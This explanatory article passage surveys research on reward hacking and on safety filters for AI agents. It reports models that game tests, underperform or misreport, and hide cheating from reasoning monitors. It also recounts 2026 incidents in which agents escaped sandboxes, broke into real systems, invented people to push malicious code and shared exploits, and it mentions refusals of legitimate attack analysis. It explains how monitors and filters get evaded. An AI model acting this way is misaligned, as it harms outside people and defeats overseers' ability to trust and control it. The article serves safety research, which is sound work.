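Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions and could earn part of the reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the other, it wrote short biographies and could score well by inventing facts. A simple judge penalty did not reduce invention in the biographies. With a more capable judge and a lower threshold for flagging answers, the rate of invention was 86 percentage points lower than in unmonitored training. In the medical task, an improved judge reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses by 23 points, to the level of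 a model trained without the faulty reward.

They measured these rates in the finished models on questions held back from training. No penalty applied during testing, so the improvement was in the weights. But the questions were the same kind as in training, so the results don't show whether the models would avoid a different form of cheating.

Developers can also reduce cheating with methods that give the model no monitor to evade. When Wong and colleagues made the programming problems easier, so that honest answers succeeded more often, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100 percent to 60 percent. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a training term that keeps the model's predictions about the words of the prompt close to those of the original model. This term kept cheating below 3 percent in three tasks where ordinary training produced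 rates of up to 100 percent.

### Penalizing the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This can make cheating easy to spot, since a model may write that it plans to fake the tests. In 2025 Baker and others at OpenAI used a monitor that read the reasoning and penalized signs of cheating. According to Wong and colleagues, Baker's team found that the penalties could fail to stop the cheating and lead to obfuscated reasoning, which no longer reveals the plan to cheat.

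A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. If it keeps cheating but doesn't mention it, it still gets the reward for passing the tests, so training can favour hidden cheating over honesty. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this to restrictive deterrence, in which the threat of punishment leads offenders to commit crimes more discreetly instead of stopping.

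As a possible solution, OpenAI proposed penalizing only the final answer, not the reasoning. However, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that this can also make the reasoning less informative, in two ways. A model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too. And because the answer follows from the reasoning, harmless-looking reasoning may lead more often to an answer that escapes the penalty, so training reinforces both. The paper introduces a countermeasure for each.

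A model's reasoning can become less informative even when no monitor is involved. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies flawed rewards as one cause. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, found another in the penalty commonly used to keep training stable, which discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. Some models trained with this penalty cheated while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

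It is less clear how much this matters for commercial models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that the company accidentally let graders see some models' reasoning during training. OpenAI found no clear loss of information in the reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* accepts that the evidence rules out a huge and obvious effect, but argues that it does not rule out serious damage. OpenAI expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make it less informative, and aims to avoid grading models' reasoning.

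### Cheating that spread to other misconduct

If a developer logs cheating but still rewards it, the effects may extend far beyond the training task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models learned to cheat, and in other settings they also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misconduct that develops from a narrow fault in training.

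In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger open model. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and told it about tricks for passing the tests, such as ending the program before they ran. They then placed it in unrelated situations. In one, the model assisted a trading firm that would expand its AI trading if one more human manager broke the rules, and the model could fabricate a violation. Average misconduct scores rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat.

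Golechha and colleagues obtained less consistent results with models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. The models usually learned to cheat, but how far this spread to other misbehavior varied greatly. Of the models that had learned about the tricks from their prompts, the most affected framed the colleague in 4 to 27 percent of their responses to the trading test. One small Olmo model that had learned about the tricks from training documents did so 65 percent of the time, while the largest GPT-OSS model hardly changed after learning to cheat from prompts. Learning to cheat can therefore lead to other misbehavior, but it does not always do so.

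The most direct remedy is to repair the tests. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with repaired tests did not show the increase in misconduct. A second remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training saying that cheating is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and others had found inoculation prompting the most reliable of the remedies they tried, but Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in their models.

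Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged in a debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. The model's statements about cheating were a poor guide to how further training would change it.

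### Remedies that fail in familiar settings

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models that behaved well in standard tests but badly when a prompt resembled the harmful part of their training. Researchers usually worry about the reverse problem, that good behaviour will not carry over to situations unlike those in training.

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful answers and computer code with hidden security flaws. Training on the flawed code alone makes the model give harmful answers to many unrelated questions. With the mixture, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to the standard questions were harmful, even when 90 percent of the examples were flawed code. But when the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python code, a model trained with only 20 percent flawed code gave harmful answers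 22.3 percent of the time.

They also tried training on the flawed code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful answers, which worked much better. The rate of harmful answers fell almost to zero in standard tests. When the prompt asked for Python, it fell to 0.41 percent, still about ten times the rate without that cue. MacDiarmid and others had likewise found that misconduct could persist in some contexts after later safety training.

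Inoculation prompting left a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When later tests on other subjects included the same prompt, 21.6 percent of the answers were harmful if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, similar prompts had no effect.

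The models in these experiments learned by copying examples rather than through reinforcement learning, so the rates may not carry over to models trained with monitors. The results still show that an investigator who tests a model in an unfamiliar setting also needs to test it in settings that resemble its training.

### Ten failures reduced by training

The evidence that training can weaken an unwanted tendency is much stronger when researchers measure the tendency in several ways. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models with roughly two to seven billion weights. Each training attempt lasted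 about half an hour on one processor.

The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public tests of each failure at once. Chen, Wen and Kirchner combined the improvements with a geometric mean, which is zero if any component is zero, so a method that reduced deception in one test but not in another would get no credit. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while ideas from human researchers closed 20 percent. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison favours the agents.

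Chen, Wen and Kirchner checked whether the changes held on a further test that the agents had never seen. The leading method improved on the original model for all ten failures. An automated auditor also tried to provoke each failure in conversations of one, three and five turns, and the selected methods helped in almost every case. When the agents had worked on only one public test, however, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

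The same methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, so they are not limited to one small model. However, Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether a particular model's improved behaviour lasts through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If later training rewarded cheating, for example, some of the old behaviour could return, much as Saunders and colleagues' game-playing agents relearned forbidden moves.

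Most of these methods did more than penalize bad attempts. About three quarters used answers that the target model had written itself, often selected or edited to show better behaviour. Nearly all the methods for reducing flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and nearly all those for reducing power seeking trained it to prefer the better of two answers. The study is therefore good evidence that training can change a disposition, but it provides little evidence on whether blocking an action and penalizing the attempt would change it as much.

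In another experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples to raise the automated audit score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 percent. The released model scored 72 percent. The agents had to discard any solution that made the model more aware of being tested, which reduces the chance that it had only learned to behave well during tests.

### Three explanations for fewer attempts

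When a monitor flags fewer attempts to cheat after training, the model may have become less inclined to cheat. It may instead have learned to hold back only when it sees signs of monitoring, or to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't recognize.

Suppose a model cheats in 25 of every 100 answers and the monitor catches 80 percent of them, so it flags 20. After training, the monitor flags only 5. If it still catches 80 percent, the model cheats in about 6 of every 100 answers. If it catches only 20 percent, the model cheats as often as before. Such a decline is realistic. In the biography task, Wong and colleagues' probe caught 68 percent of the invented answers in the probe's own training data, but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during the model's training.

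When developers use the same monitor to train a model and to measure the result, the best-supported explanation for a fall in measured cheating is that the cheating has become harder to see. Wong and colleagues could detect such cheating because they separately checked whether the answer overwrote the tests. Measuring with a different judge is a weaker safeguard, since the small model's disguises also worked on judges it had never encountered.

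There is less direct evidence that penalties teach models to behave well only when they see signs of monitoring. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model's misconduct can depend on small cues, but those cues came from the training examples and were unrelated to oversight. OpenAI has observed an increase in what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might be grading or overseeing it. OpenAI does not consider metagaming harmful in itself, but a model needs this kind of reasoning to adapt its behaviour to a monitor.

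Wong and colleagues' tests cannot rule out this explanation. Their held-out questions looked like the training questions, so the model had no sign that the penalty no longer applied. A model that had learned to be honest only in tasks of that kind would have done just as well. Separating the two possibilities would require giving the model the same task with and without signs of monitoring, and then a different task with a different way to cheat.

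Chen, Wen and Kirchner found improvement in several kinds of test, including one not used to develop the methods, so a weaker tendency to cheat most plausibly explains much of it. But a model may cheat less overall and also disguise more of the cheating that remains. The improved judge in the biography task probably weakened the tendency to invent facts, since the finished model invented far fewer on new questions. The simple penalties in the coding task mostly changed how the model cheated.

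## When a filter is removed, fails or is missing in a new setting

People sometimes switch a filter off to test a model, to use it inside the company that built it, or to give a trusted customer fuller access. A filter can also stay on and miss a harmful action. Or a model may run in a setting its filter doesn't cover, because the developer has published the weights, offered the model through another interface or connected it to new tools. In each case, the amount of harm depends on what the model attempts when nothing stops it.

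### How much harm the filter was holding back

Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions in every million it takes. A filter that catches 99 percent of them lets one through. Without the filter, if the agent keeps making attempts at the same rate, it carries out all 100.

In general, removing a filter multiplies the harm by

1 / (1 − share caught)

If a model keeps attempting harmful actions at the same rate, removing a filter that catches 90 percent of them multiplies the number that succeed by 10. For a filter that catches 99.9 percent, the factor is 1,000. A better filter therefore means a larger jump when someone removes it, and a good safety record with that filter in place is weaker evidence about the model itself.

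Removing the filter from a small part of the work can greatly increase the harm. If 1 percent of the million actions run without it, those 10,000 actions include one harmful act on average. The 990,000 filtered actions also include about one, so the unfiltered 1 percent accounts for about half the harm. Its share may be higher in practice, because people tend to remove filters for the most dangerous tasks. If the attempt rate in the unfiltered actions were one in 100, they would include 100 harmful acts.

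### Hacking tests without the usual safeguards

Many released models have cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking. OpenAI runs some of its hacking evaluations without them to estimate the most a model can do. Much of the public evidence on unfiltered models therefore comes from tests in which models are told to hack, where harmful attempts are probably far more common than in ordinary work.

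The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and left the internet open so agents could download tools. In July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of these runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

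In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nine runs out of 43 is about 21 percent, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, so agents believed they could not succeed within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. However, some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to complete the task.

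AISI reports no matching runs with the classifiers on, so its figures don't show how much difference the classifiers would have made. Such runs would also be hard to interpret, because a classifier that blocks hacking might have stopped the whole exercise, including the parts AISI wanted the agents to do.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during its hacking evaluations. The cyber safeguards used in its released products were off, and a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

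Anthropic first concluded that the models had mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. If that fully explained the incidents, they would reveal little about what the models do when they know the harm is real. But when Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated versions of the UK test, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

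The largest incident was at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents in its hacking evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite independent investigators who counted about 700 agents in the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The safeguards OpenAI uses in its products were not running.

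The tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in this evaluation, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task there as a solved one.

### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with a product's system prompt and harness than with the simpler, more generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The harness is the program that passes commands and results between the model and the computer. OpenAI's technical report refers to the product as ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another.

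OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is a fall in the attempt rate itself, because the system prompt and the harness steer the model towards safer actions. A filter that catches 99 percent of attempts would also achieve a hundredfold reduction, but by blocking attempts the model has made. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so their separate effects can't be determined from the figure. If the weights were the same in both setups, anyone who ran them with a generic prompt could expect the higher rate to return.

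OpenAI tested its action filter separately by running its automatic reviewer on records of the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. If the product setup cut 100 attempts to one, and the reviewer caught 90 percent of those that remained, the two protections together would reduce harm a thousandfold. This assumes that the reviewer recognizes the remaining attempts as easily as those the prompt prevented. They might be harder to recognize, since a model that has read the rules may present a forbidden action as a permitted one.

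More than one protection was missing in each of the 2026 cases.

| Case | Protections missing or not working | Evidence on the difference they would have made |
|---|---|---|
| UK hacking challenge | Cyber classifiers, limits on internet use, live monitoring | No matching runs reported |
| Claude incidents | Cyber safeguards, isolation from the internet | Anthropic ran its safeguards on records of three incidents |
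| Hugging Face incident | Screening of dangerous tasks, product prompt and harness, action filter, monitoring of reasoning | OpenAI compared two setups in a new evaluation and ran its filters on records |

Running a filter on a record of an agent's past actions shows whether the filter would have blocked them, but not what the agent would have done next. Blocked agents sometimes try another way to do the same thing. A matched comparison would run the same model on the same tasks, changing only whether the filter is on, in an environment where the model could do no damage.

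In a post about long-running models, OpenAI describes a test that came closer to this. The company took a small set of situations from internal use in which a model had taken misaligned actions and replayed them with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The test is evidence about what the safeguards catch, but it does not measure how often the model takes misaligned actions, because OpenAI chose situations where the model had already done so.

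### When the filter misses

Anthropic found that its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that auto mode would have blocked two. A monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation in which nobody was at risk. Auto mode's classifier does not read the model's reasoning.

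Even a good filter can fail against an agent that keeps trying. If a filter catches 99 percent of harmful actions and its misses are independent, an agent that makes 50 attempts has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one past it. If the surrounding program stops the agent after three refusals, the chance falls to about 3 percent. Such a limit can therefore reduce the risk more than a modest improvement in the filter.

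A filter's misses are often not independent. When one agent finds a gap and tells the others, the filter's average catch rate no longer applies to actions that use that gap. OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries on a message board they had created on a server meant for software packages. On 5 July, OpenAI's security team opened an incident about trouble on that server. The team later closed a known gap and rebuilt the server, which erased the board. By 8 July, agents had set up another board and regained access to the internet. The repair interrupted their access for a few days but did not change what they tried to do.

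If a filter misses a harmful action during training, the AI system's disposition can get worse. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, so training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The small experiments had already suggested that this could happen.

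### Settings the filter never covered

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and decide whether to run the model with a filter. The weights contain only what the model learned in training.

A company may offer one model through several interfaces with different safeguards. Suppose testers use an interface for software developers to ask a chatbot practical questions about voting, and many of the answers are wrong. The company could object that some of its safeguards do not run on that interface, and that users of the ordinary product would get better answers.

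Researchers could largely settle such a dispute by asking the same version of the model the same questions through both interfaces on the same day. If the error rates were similar, the missing safeguards would have made little difference.

New tools can create a similar gap. A filter that checks an agent's computer commands may not check messages the agent sends from a newly added email account. In the UK tests, AISI gave agents internet access to download software, and some agents used it to contact real people. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not reconsider it quickly enough as models became more capable. A more capable model can therefore make an existing setup unsafe even if the tools and filter stay the same.

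### The argument for never removing the filter

One response to these problems is to keep the filter on permanently and stop relying on the model's disposition, which is hard to verify and can change with further training. Developers then don't have to prove that the model would behave well without a filter.

The usual objection is that a filter makes the system worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* answers this for an ideal case. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a in situation s. A perfect filter meets two conditions:

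- φ(s, a) is always safe, meaning that it keeps the system in situations from which it can avoid failure indefinitely.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

Everything the filter executes is safe, by the first condition, so no policy behind the filter can earn more than the best safe one. A policy that proposes only safe actions passes through unchanged, by the second condition, so the best safe policy is still available to the learner. The highest reward with the filter therefore equals the highest reward that any safe policy could earn, and the algorithm can optimize for reward alone while the filter ensures safety. In simulated tests, the filtered systems had no violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

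The theorem applies only to executed actions, not proposed ones. As in the water-tank example, two controllers can earn the same optimal reward even though only one of them is safe without the shield.

*Turning Safety into Competence* applied the approach to a harder robotics problem. It trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The method first trains a filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail, then trains a policy to play the game with that filter in place. In simulation, the resulting robots won more often than those trained by eight other methods, including some that used penalties to train the policy to be safe. The policy adapts to the filter without any extra reward for doing so, because the filter's interventions affect whether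 it wins. The benefit depends on using the same filter in training and in play.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk while keeping clear of a protected area that represented a person. The policy received only the ordinary task reward and learned to work with a neural network filter. It achieved a safety rate of 99.95 percent and kept 97 percent of the reward that an unfiltered robot earned. When a hard push left no safe action, the filter favoured the least harmful action, and the robot fell away from the person instead of keeping its balance.

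### How real filters differ from the perfect one

Zhang and colleagues caution that their learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the theorem does not guarantee that the real robot is safe. If their figure means one violation in 2,000 runs, a million runs would include about 500 violations.

A robot's designers can at least define failure with a formula, such as one based on the distance between its body and the ground, but a coding agent's filter has no such formula. Submitting code to a public project is normally harmless, and whether a submission causes harm depends on what the code does and who has agreed to it. The filter has to classify each submission without a formula, and it will sometimes be wrong.

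The filter will sometimes block safe actions by mistake, which the second condition rules out. After the July attack, Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. PromptArmor quotes Hugging Face as saying that Claude models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Blocking too much can lead to the filter's removal, because such refusals give companies a reason to exempt trusted customers from it.

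The theorem also assumes that the same filter is always in use. This assumption failed in the 2026 hacking tests because people deliberately switched the safeguards off. They had a legitimate reason, since a developer who never removes the filter cannot measure how much harm it prevents. "Never remove the filter" is therefore more workable as a rule for real-world use, with an exception for tests that have another barrier around them.

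Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend "safeguard parity", which would give models in testing the same protection as models in products. Testers can't match that protection exactly when they are measuring what a model can do without its filter, but they can replace the filter with another protection. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute limited internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its tests before resuming most of its evaluations. In a later post, AISI (2026) said it aims for the test environment to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

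Finally, the theorem assumes that no action can alter the filter. A real filter runs on a computer that a capable agent may be able to access. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. If an agent can change or disable its own filter, the guarantee no longer holds. Developers who rely on a permanent filter therefore have to protect it from the model it restrains.
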